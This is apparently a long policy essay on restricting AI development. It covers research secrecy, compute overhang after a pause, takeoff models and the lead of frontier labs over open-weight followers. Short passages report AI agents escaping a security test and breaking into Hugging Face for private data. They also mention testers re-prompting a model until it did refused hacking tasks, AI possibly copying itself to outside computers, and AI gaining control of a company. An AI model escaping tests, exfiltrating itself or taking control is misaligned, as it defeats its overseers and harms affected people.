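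Withholding papers didn't conceal the main idea. By 1941 Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States were all studying nuclear weapons. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Germany had an idea similar to Turner's within about two months, and so did physicists in Cambridge. Withholding papers also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded that the physicists who had been writing them were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

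Secrecy also did not slow the country that was furthest ahead. The United States kept its results from others while working on an atomic bomb as fast as it could, and tested one in 1945. An AI company that withholds its techniques but keeps using them is in a similar position.

The physicists had an easier task in one way, because knowing how a bomb works still left a country years of industrial work away from having one, whereas an AI company could try a new training technique on its existing chips within days. A few months of secrecy therefore left other countries with less to catch up on in 1940 than it might in AI. It also took a war to persuade the physicists to cooperate, and AI researchers don't yet have a comparable reason to do so.

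### How long an idea stays secret

The fission case suggests that general ideas are harder to keep secret than precise measurements. AI has a similar example. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and didn't explain in detail how the model was trained. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training a model of comparable ability. Secrecy may have lasted about fourteen months, counting from OpenAI's reported prototype of November 2023, but only four of those months came after the release. Once a product is on sale, competitors can see that something works, even if they don't know how it was made.

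People also take ideas with them when they leave a company. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, most of them to start their own companies. Even if a company stops former employees from copying files, they can still remember which experiments failed. Scher notes that the most valuable secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which are especially hard to protect.

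How long a withheld idea stays secret depends on how many other groups are looking for it. Suppose that any one group would take ten years on average to find it. If 20 groups search independently, the first will find it after six months on average. If a ban leaves only two groups, the average rises to five years. Real groups read the same papers and try similar things, so extra groups shorten the wait by less than this. Even so, withholding should work much better together with a ban than on its own.

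Automated researchers would further shorten the time it takes others to rediscover an unpublished technique. A company that runs millions of them can test a vast number of ideas, although copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. The evidence on whether AI can find new techniques is mixed. Jaffe and Sherburn found no new components in the AI submissions they checked, but their research problems were small, and AI has found new methods in mathematics. Automated researchers could also use clues from competitors. If a competitor's model costs half as much to run, that shows the saving is possible, and they can search for it.

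Withholding a technique therefore delays other researchers by months in a crowded field, and possibly by years in one where few others work. Even months could matter, because a fast takeoff could fit years of progress into them. But during a takeoff, AI might also rediscover the technique much faster than people would have.

### The cost to safety research and open science

Safety research often makes AI more capable. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. The method later helped turn language models that only continued a text into assistants such as ChatGPT. Under Article VIII, officials could easily have counted this method, now one of the most widely used safety techniques, as an improvement to frontier models, and they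 might have banned it.

Anthropic's redactions raise a similar problem. Data on how quickly models improve, and on what limits them, help outsiders judge the danger but also help competitors decide what to work on. No publication rule can allow one use and prevent the other, because the use depends on who reads the data.

Open publication also lets outsiders find errors and gives students and researchers in poorer countries access to the field. A ban would threaten these benefits, and Scher warns that governments could misuse the checks used to enforce it for political repression, surveillance or suppressing legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the rules badly, he warns. Tracking the whereabouts of scientists who have committed no crime is a serious intrusion anywhere, and it would give some governments a dangerous power.

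Defenders of restrictions reply that much of this is avoidable. The "controlled" category would let sensitive safety work continue under supervision. Automated reviewers could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors wouldn't see the rest. Article IX's annotations also mention a centre, which grew out of American efforts to dismantle Soviet weapons, that funded civilian work for former weapons scientists. A similar programme could give AI researchers a reason not to join a secret project.

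Scher and colleagues' possible conditions for ending the restrictions also include years of proven success in alignment research, which studies how to make AI act as people intend. This gives governments a strong reason to protect such research, because a ban that stifled it might never end. However, some alignment methods may fail only on systems more capable than any the agreement would allow.

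A ban would at least give outside researchers time to study existing models, whereas merely withholding techniques from publication doesn't, because the companies' models keep improving while outsiders learn less about how they work.

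## Whether restraint stores up a larger jump for later

Restricting AI development could cause the kind of jump that supporters of restrictions want to prevent. Suppose governments ban large training runs for several years while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better techniques. When the ban ends, developers can use all the new chips and techniques at once. AI might then improve within months by as much as it would have during the whole ban, and nobody would have been able to study the systems in between. People who make this objection often conclude that steady progress, starting now, would be safer than a pause.

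How to design a pause is now a practical question. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

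### A three-year pause in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that governments stop large training runs for three years, while the number of installed chips doubles and techniques become three times as efficient each year. At the end of the pause, there would be 8 times as many chips, and techniques would be 27 times as efficient. A developer using the same share of the world's chips as before could then do a training run with 216 times as much effective compute.

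| What continues during the pause | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and efficiency research | 8 times | 27 times | 216 times |
| Efficiency research only | none | 27 times | 27 times |
| Chip production only | 8 times | none | 8 times |
| Both, at half the usual pace | 2.8 times | 5.2 times | about 15 times |
| Neither | none | none | no jump |

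Without a pause, the same 216-fold growth would have happened over three years, with a sixfold increase each year. The harm comes from fitting those increases into less time, and it depends on how quickly developers catch up and how far away dangerous AI was to begin with.

Suppose they catch up completely within a year of the pause ending. In that year they make four years' worth of progress, three that the pause held back and one that would have happened anyway. The next table compares this with progress resuming at its old pace.

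| Distance to dangerous AI at the normal pace | Arrival with no pause | Arrival after a pause and full catch-up | Arrival after a pause and no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.9 years | 6.5 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 13 years |

In the middle row, the bad case, a three-year pause with full catch-up delays dangerous AI by only four and a half months. The last year's worth of progress before it, when researchers would have the most relevant systems to study, takes three months instead of twelve. If dangerous AI is ten years away, developers use up the overhang long before then, and the pause makes no difference. If it is two years away, the last year's worth of progress also takes three months, but the pause delays dangerous AI by a year and a half. The 2023 essay *Against argument from overhang risk* makes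 a similar point, that a pause clearly gains time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended.

One reader of that essay calculated a far larger jump of about 32,000 times after three years. The calculation assumes that hardware and techniques each improve fourfold a year and that developers become willing to spend twice as much each year. The hardware figure looks too high. With Genewein and colleagues' growth rates for hardware and spending, the jump would be about 1,400 times if techniques improved threefold a year. Both calculations assume that budgets keep growing even though nobody can spend the money on large training runs.

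### The case for developing AI early

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people there considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because an early start would mean "less of a compute overhang". AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar opinion, that faster work now makes progress smoother and that smoothness matters more than how long progress takes.

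Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, set out the best case they could for Altman's view, though neither fully accepts it. They agree that a late, slow takeoff would be better still, but argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI comes early. When they wrote, the handful of companies at the frontier were all Western and most took the risks of AI seriously, so those companies might find it easier to agree to slow down than a larger and more varied group would later. The overhang of chips was also plausibly smaller than it would be in future, and a ban on large training runs would increase it.

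They also argue that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because safety researchers can then run experiments on very capable systems and use each generation of AI to help align the next. Governments tend to regulate problems they have already seen, and the public learns to live with AI by using it. Reaching human-level AI sooner could therefore be worthwhile if it made the takeoff longer.

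Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much time it gains now, how much it loses later, and how much more valuable the later time is. Two readers offered guesses without data. One guessed that a pause gains six months now and loses three months later. The other guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now. If both are right, the three lost months are worth thirty of today's, and the pause is a net loss. If a pause gains six months and loses three, it is worthwhile when later time is less than twice as valuable as time now.

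Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, explains why faster development now might not make takeoff slower. Training runs have grown partly because developers have kept spending more on them. Developers will eventually reach the most they are willing to spend, and training compute can then grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper. If human-level AI arrives after that point, developers can't speed up the takeoff by suddenly spending more. If it arrives earlier, they will still have plenty of room to increase spending during the takeoff, so spending more today mostly brings human-level AI closer. The case for early development is therefore strongest if human-level AI is far away.

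Gloor also doubted that people would recognise the valuable period when it came, and thought it might already have begun. That was debatable in May 2023, but it has become more plausible since METR found AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If takeoff is close, a pause today would give researchers extra time with systems near the dangerous level, the kind of time Hadshar and Lintz value most. DeepSeek's success has also weakened another of their premises, because the companies near the frontier are no longer all Western.

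### A model of how pausing could backfire

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* estimates how restrictions would change the speed of takeoff. It measures AI capability as the sum of the logarithms of training spending, operations per dollar, and software efficiency. Each has a fixed amount of room left to grow, which the author calls an overhang. Takeoff begins when the total reaches the equivalent of 10³⁶ FLOP.

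Because that level is fixed, using up one overhang leaves more of the others. If developers spend more before takeoff, they reach the starting level with less progress in chips and software, so more of that progress is still available when takeoff begins. The speed at that moment is the sum, over the three overhangs, of

initial size × share remaining × rate of use

Room for better software can be used up the fastest, because improving software doesn't require building a supercomputer or a chip factory. A takeoff that begins with a lot of room for better software is therefore faster than one that begins with a lot of room for more spending.

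A second effect in the model is that spending more on training lets a developer run more copies of the trained AI as researchers, because the same supercomputer can do both. If spending on training rises a hundredfold, the developer can train an AI ten times as large on ten times as much data, and the supercomputer can then run ten times as many copies. The author assumes that copies duplicate some of each other's work, so ten times as many do only about three times as much research.

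The author then tested what happens if developers use up the spending overhang three times as fast before takeoff. The table gives the maximum takeoff speed in orders of magnitude per year.

| Version of the model | Normal spending | Faster early spending |
|---|---|---|
| Overhangs only | 25.5 | 28 |
| Overhangs and extra AI researchers | 24 | 52 |

In the version with only overhangs, takeoff speeds up by about 10%. Adding the AI researchers more than doubles it, so most of the effect comes from how many copies a developer can run.

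The sizes of these effects depend on arbitrary settings. The model's nine parameters are a size and a delay for each overhang, plus three constants. The author set one constant so that takeoff would begin around 2040, and assumed that once takeoff begins, developers use up the overhangs at a basic rate 100 times higher. The third constant, which sets the strength of the AI researchers' effect, is also somewhat arbitrary. A speed of 52 orders of magnitude a year could last only briefly, since Forethought estimates that software has 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement left in total. The author calls the numbers illustrative and puts more weight on the relative increase, but the relative increase also depends on the settings. The direction of the result is more robust, because it requires only that takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability and that software improves fastest afterwards.

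The author simulated only higher spending, but argued that pausing software research would have a similar effect. By the same logic, limiting spending on training should make takeoff slower, because developers would need more software progress to reach the level where takeoff begins and could run fewer AI researchers once they got there. The model is therefore evidence for limiting training runs while research continues, and against restricting research while training runs keep growing. The three-year example gives the opposite answer for training runs because its limit disappears overnight, whereas spending in the model stays low until takeoff begins.

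In the model, "overhang" also includes improvements that nobody has discovered yet. A ban on research leaves these for AI to find later without adding to them. This makes takeoff faster only if AI becomes good enough at research anyway, for example through larger training runs. If governments limited those runs too, takeoff would start later, but nothing in the model would make it faster.

The author expected early investment to soften the takeoff but found the opposite. Raising investment in Davidson's more detailed takeoff model produced the same trend, though the author didn't consider this enough to confirm the result. One reader objected that the room for more spending doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, and so thought the model underestimates the benefits of increasing spending quickly today.

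### Would developers catch up?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* puts the result of a pause somewhere between full catch-up and progress resuming at its old pace. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better AI also brings in revenue, attracts researchers and produces useful data, and a pause would reduce all of these.

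*Against argument from overhang risk* adds that a pause would reduce demand for chips. Manufacturers would then invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Critics replied that chips have many other uses and that demand for running existing models would keep growing. Investment in new hardware also wouldn't fall for a few years, because companies have already committed to it. One critic thought that stopping only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem.

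The critics have the better argument if the pause covers only large training runs. Companies would still need chips for experiments, which use most of their research compute, and for serving customers. A pause on most AI research would reduce demand for chips much more, but sales of AI computing power have been growing so quickly that many new chips could still accumulate during a long pause, even if that growth fell sharply.

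History offers little guidance. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for technologies that leapt forward after a pause and concluded that there were no examples. After a reader suggested the navies of the period between the world wars, when treaties limited warships, Heninger checked the total tonnage of many navies and found signs of an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The American case is ambiguous because the approach of the Second World War was reason enough to build ships quickly. AI Impacts doubts that any close parallel exists. Few technologies depend on an input that accumulates while people aren't allowed to use it, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that AI wouldn't catch up after a pause.

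The speed of catch-up matters as much as its size. *Against argument from overhang risk* points out that researchers lose no time to an overhang if using it up takes as long as the takeoff would have taken anyway. According to the essay, developers would probably need more than a few months, because some steps can't begin until others have finished. But three three-month training runs, each six times as large as the last, would use up the whole 216-fold jump in nine months. Preparing such runs would normally add time, though AI that does research could shorten the preparation.

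### How a pause ends

If governments control how a pause ends, they can avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in steps. In the three-year example, they could let training runs grow sixfold every year after the pause, which would restore the old pace without any catch-up. The overhang would remain, but developers couldn't use it all at once.

The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, favors limits that rise slowly from the start over a complete stop. The aim is to spend as long as possible at the capability levels where preparation is most useful, and nobody can predict exactly when AI will reach them. A six-month pause that ends before then would add no time at those levels and might take some away. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* suggests spreading progress equivalent to that of 2025 over five to ten years. One reader replied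 that the right speed is as hard to judge as the right moment to pause, and that governments could enforce a pause more easily because it is simpler.

Others would require a decision to end a pause. Ord, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith thinks the picture of a single pause followed by an unrestricted race is probably misleading. He would have regulators apply safety standards at each new level of capability and let developers who meet the standards continue.

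In a 2023 debate over Nora Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said nobody was proposing this. The critic described a pause as a stopgap while countries negotiated permanent rules. Belrose answered that calling it a stopgap doesn't guarantee that the rules will follow.

Belrose's answer matters because a pause may end suddenly and against its supporters' wishes, even if governments plan a gradual ending. AI Impacts notes that a law could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could panic about a rival's progress. A growing overhang also makes such an ending more likely. felipecalerof explains that it makes forbidden capabilities cheaper to reach, so more groups can afford them, and increases the reward for being the first to break the rules. After three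 years in the example, a developer would need less than a twentieth as much computing to match a model from before the pause.

### What the extra time is worth

A pause could be worthwhile even if it ends in a larger jump, provided researchers use the time to make AI safer. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic though he writes in a personal capacity, lists overhangs among the downsides of restraint but still supports being ready to slow down.

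About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith uses 0.1% for the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today compared with future generations. He thinks the first few years of a pause could easily achieve this.

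That calculation assumes the pause has no harmful side effects. If an overhang caused a jump at the end of a three-year pause, and that jump added two percentage points of risk, each year would have to reduce the risk by about another 0.7 points to make up for it. Nobody has a good estimate of either number, but comparing the two is more useful than asking only whether a jump would occur.

The benefit also depends on what researchers can do during the pause. Belrose's critics read the essay as saying that alignment research needs larger models, which a pause would rule out. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, while one today would leave them with models that already do part of AI research. Carlsmith would let researchers keep using such models for alignment research, including to automate it. This requires a lot of compute, so governments would have to stop anyone from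 using the same chips and models to make AI more capable.

### Warning of an overhang while building chips

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Altman cited overhang as a reason to develop AI early and then built far more computing hardware. It calls the argument an excuse. Whatever his motives, the two policies conflict. The case for starting early was that few chips would be available for a sudden jump, and building more removes that advantage.

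A defender could answer that developers will immediately use the new chips for better AI, so progress stays continuous and no unused stock builds up. This is reasonable if chips are what limits progress. But if somebody discovers a much better technique, even chips already in use count as an overhang, because their owners can switch them to the new AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that using nearly all the world's computing power for the smartest AI wouldn't prevent a jump. That AI might discover techniques and chip designs that soon make it possible to run thousands of smarter AIs that think much faster than humans. Once training ended, the freed hardware could also run many copies of the AI, as in the backfire model.

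Companies that cite overhang as a reason not to pause should, by their own reasoning, support limits on chip production. Their argument for early development could still be sound even if their reasons for building more chips are bad. A consistent version of that argument would use existing compute while slowing the growth of new supply.

### Which restrictions are exposed

AI Impacts notes that the objection that restraint stores up a larger jump doesn't apply to every way of slowing AI. Keeping ideas from spreading, or making compute more expensive, doesn't leave developers with unused resources that they can suddenly start using. The objection applies most clearly to a limit on training runs that doesn't also limit the supply of chips and techniques.

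| Restriction | What accumulates | Exposure to a later jump |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on large training runs | Chips and techniques | High, unless governments lift it gradually |
| Lasting cap on the size of training runs | Chips and techniques | High if the cap collapses or someone evades it |
| Cap that rises steadily | Fewer unused chips and techniques | Moderate, depending on how slowly it rises |
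| Cap on total research compute | Chips, but fewer new techniques | Moderate |
| Limit on chip production | Techniques | Lower, because the hardware doesn't grow |
| Limits on chips, research and training runs together | Very little | Low while all three hold |

For catastrophic risks, felipecalerof mainly proposes a cap on total research compute, with a tax on smaller amounts and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. The cap on research compute slows both the discovery and the use of techniques, which a cap on training runs alone doesn't do. But companies could still buy chips to serve customers and switch them to research if the rules collapsed.

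MIRI's draft agreement limits training runs and restricts research, so it avoids much of the build-up of techniques. Chips could still accumulate unless the coalition used its power to limit production. If the number of chips doubled every year, there would be 32 times as many after five years and about 1,000 times as many after ten. The coalition would have to set the limit early, because shutting down chips that companies have already paid for would be much harder than not making them.

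## What restrictions do to the gap between leaders and followers

A restriction can limit diffusion (the spread of chips, techniques and trained models to more developers) or the frontier (how far the most advanced developer may go). Export controls and keeping research unpublished limit diffusion. They barely constrain the company most likely to start a takeoff, because it already has the chips, methods and models. They may even help it a little, since it can buy chips that its rivals can't.

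Whether to allow open-weight models and whether to control the pace of AI development are separate questions, though people often conflate them. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two open letters from the summer of 2026, one defending open-weight models and the other calling for control over the pace of development, and someone could consistently sign both.

### How a lead grows or shrinks

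Suppose a follower is three units of progress behind the leader and both advance one unit a year, so the lead is three years. If shared ideas raise both to 10 units a year, the gap stays at three units, but the follower can cover it in about four months. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows to 12 units after a year, or 12 years at the follower's pace.

| Leader's pace (units a year) | Follower's pace | Gap after one year | Time to cover the gap at the follower's pace |
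|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 units | 3 years |
| 10 | 10 | 3 units | about 4 months |
| 10 | 5 | 8 units | about 19 months |
| 10 | 1 | 12 units | 12 years |

The last row assumes that the follower never speeds up. Suppose instead that it speeds up when it reaches the point where the leader did. After the first year, it needs two more years to reach that point and another year to cover the next 10 units. It therefore reaches the position the leader held after the first year three years late, instead of 12. By then the leader is 30 units ahead.

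Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from military history that a lead could let one project dominate the world even if takeoff were gradual. Since the Industrial Revolution, he argued, the strongest country has several times been able to defeat the entire world of 30 years earlier, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads that long, so he put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at over 30%.

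The leader wouldn't have to invent more than everyone else combined, because it could use all the published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Kokotajlo also doubted that spying would speed up as much as research would. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused leads counted in ideas with leads counted in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point the same number of seconds after the first. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind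 both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot.

Published research helps both leaders and followers advance, so limiting its diffusion makes a decisive lead more likely. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. In the example, the leader advances 10 units a year, seven of them from ideas everyone shares, and the follower adds nothing of its own. The lead first drops from three years to about five months, then grows to ten months after a year and fifteen after two.

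One reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. If dominating requires a lead equal to 30 years of progress at the old pace, a leader whose rivals speed up equally never reaches it, while one that speeds up alone reaches it in three years.

Even that might not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. In an interview that Rodriguez summarises, two guests argue that an attacker could hardly be certain a first strike would work, because nobody can test one on the real target. Kokotajlo mainly imagines a scenario without war, in which a company gains control of its own government through lobbying and activism, possibly after its AI has gained control of the company.

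### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models give the best public evidence of how fast capabilities spread. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

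Later estimates for particular skills are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in visual reasoning (from a September 2026 test on furniture assembly) and six to seven months in computer security (from October). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports July tests of security skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

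| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |

These numbers don't establish a trend, because the tests differ. The lag AISI measured was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had since shrunk. But GLM-5.2 was catching up with models from before April 2026. That month, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in security skills that AISI has seen, and AISI doesn't claim to know how soon open models will match them.

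The true lag is probably longer than Epoch AI's general estimate, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and companies don't release all their best models. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the leader's pace rose tenfold and open models stayed four months behind, those four months would contain more than three years of progress at the old pace.

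### Copying, distillation and theft

Many of these followers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers how they stay so close. He doubts that they invent new methods faster, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Followers do copy quickly. For example, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But a follower that learned a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders copy from followers too.

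Followers gain more from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it to Claude. Anthropic says they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

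Ho is more cautious about how much distillation helps. He guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. Distillation also transfers less ability to smaller models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80% on a competition mathematics test. A distilled model with nearly as many parameters in use at any one time scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29%.

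Followers can distil only models they can query, so if a company keeps its best models for its own research, followers can't distil them, even without government restrictions. Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to do this. Meanwhile, the leader can run more copies of better AI researchers. Ho thinks this could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same, and Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely for the same reason.

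Theft is different because the thief gets a finished model without having to train it. In the example where the leader is 12 units ahead, stealing its model would close the whole gap at once, and two developers would then be in a takeoff instead of one. The thief would probably fall behind again. In the growth model with λ = 0.6 and labour as the only input, a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute would advance at a quarter of its pace and be 7.5 units behind a year later.

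Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies run some of their automated research systems on networks with no outside connection. This would also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself to outside computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to obtain private information.

### Proliferation or concentration

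The obvious argument for limiting diffusion is that fewer groups could then start a takeoff, deliberately or carelessly. AISI also points out that developers who release a model openly permanently give up the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, all of which developers of closed models can do. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, so lengthening it has some value even if every capability eventually spreads.

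A longer lead might also reduce racing. A company with a four-month lead loses all of it by pausing for four months to test a model. If its rival would need 12 years to catch up, the company could pause for a year and lose little of its lead. This assumes that the company would use its lead that way, and that rival governments would not intervene. Kokotajlo now leans towards openness rather than secrecy. Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with others, in which the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

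The main argument against limiting diffusion is that doing so concentrates power. Chan and colleagues observe that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. They suggest that diffusion could help preserve those checks, and warn that a government could abuse a badly designed limit to slow every company except a favourite. Some suspect the companies of wanting limits that hold back their rivals. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, calling the leading closed developers "already a duopoly" that wants the government to eliminate its open-source competitors.

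But open weights are too weak a check on power to support this argument. Someone who downloads a model can run it only on their own chips, while the leader can run millions of copies of a better one. Spreading models without chips does more to keep prices down than to restrain a company during a takeoff. A rival developer with a comparable data centre would be a much stronger check, but a takeoff could also start there.

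The attack on Hugging Face became the standard example of why defenders need open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and did in hours what would usually take days. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission".

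Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can rebuild its defences. The same model also helps both attackers and defenders. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for about $1,000 each.

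Hugging Face's experience supports giving defenders models that will handle attack code, but that doesn't necessarily require letting everyone download them. AI companies could approve security teams in advance and lift the filters on their closed models for them. Those teams would also get better tools, since CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at security work than the strongest closed American models. However, teams would need approval before an attack, and a small hospital or a company out of favour with the provider might not get it.

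Outside scrutiny is harder to replace. Some safety experiments require access to a model's weights, and AISI says its researchers rely on open models for part of their work. Companies are publishing less, and Anthropic has redacted much of METR's evidence, so open models are among the few advanced systems that anyone can examine freely. But a takeoff would begin in the leaders' internal models, so outsiders need access to those models to see one coming, whether or not open models are restricted.

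### Limits that bind the leader

Some limits apply to whichever developer is ahead. Ord lists caps on how much capabilities may increase per month, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Chan and colleagues would also have governments oversee data centres that run automated research and prepare ways to pause particular workloads there.

| Measure | Effect on followers | Effect on the leader |
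|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow those in the targeted countries | Almost none |
| Unpublished methods, blocked distillation, better security | Slow their catching up | Almost none |
| Ban on open-weight releases | Slows groups that build on them | Almost none |
| Limit on world chip production | Slows them | Slows it |
| Cap on a company's research compute | Slows only those large enough to reach it | Slows it |
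| Speed limit, or pause at a set capability | None until they reach the limit | Slows it |

When only the leader has reached a limit, its lead shrinks. If the leader in the original example stopped completely, the follower would catch up in three years. With the lags measured in 2026, open-weight developers might catch up in well under a year. They would probably take longer than the lag suggests, because they would have less left to copy or distil as they got closer.

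Once several groups have caught up, any of them can become the new leader by breaking the speed limit. A limit on today's leading companies therefore has to cover their followers, including those in other countries, before they catch up. Limits on diffusion don't directly slow the leader, but they can provide some of the time needed to negotiate this wider coverage. Open-weight models released during the negotiations would remain available to anyone who later refused to comply.
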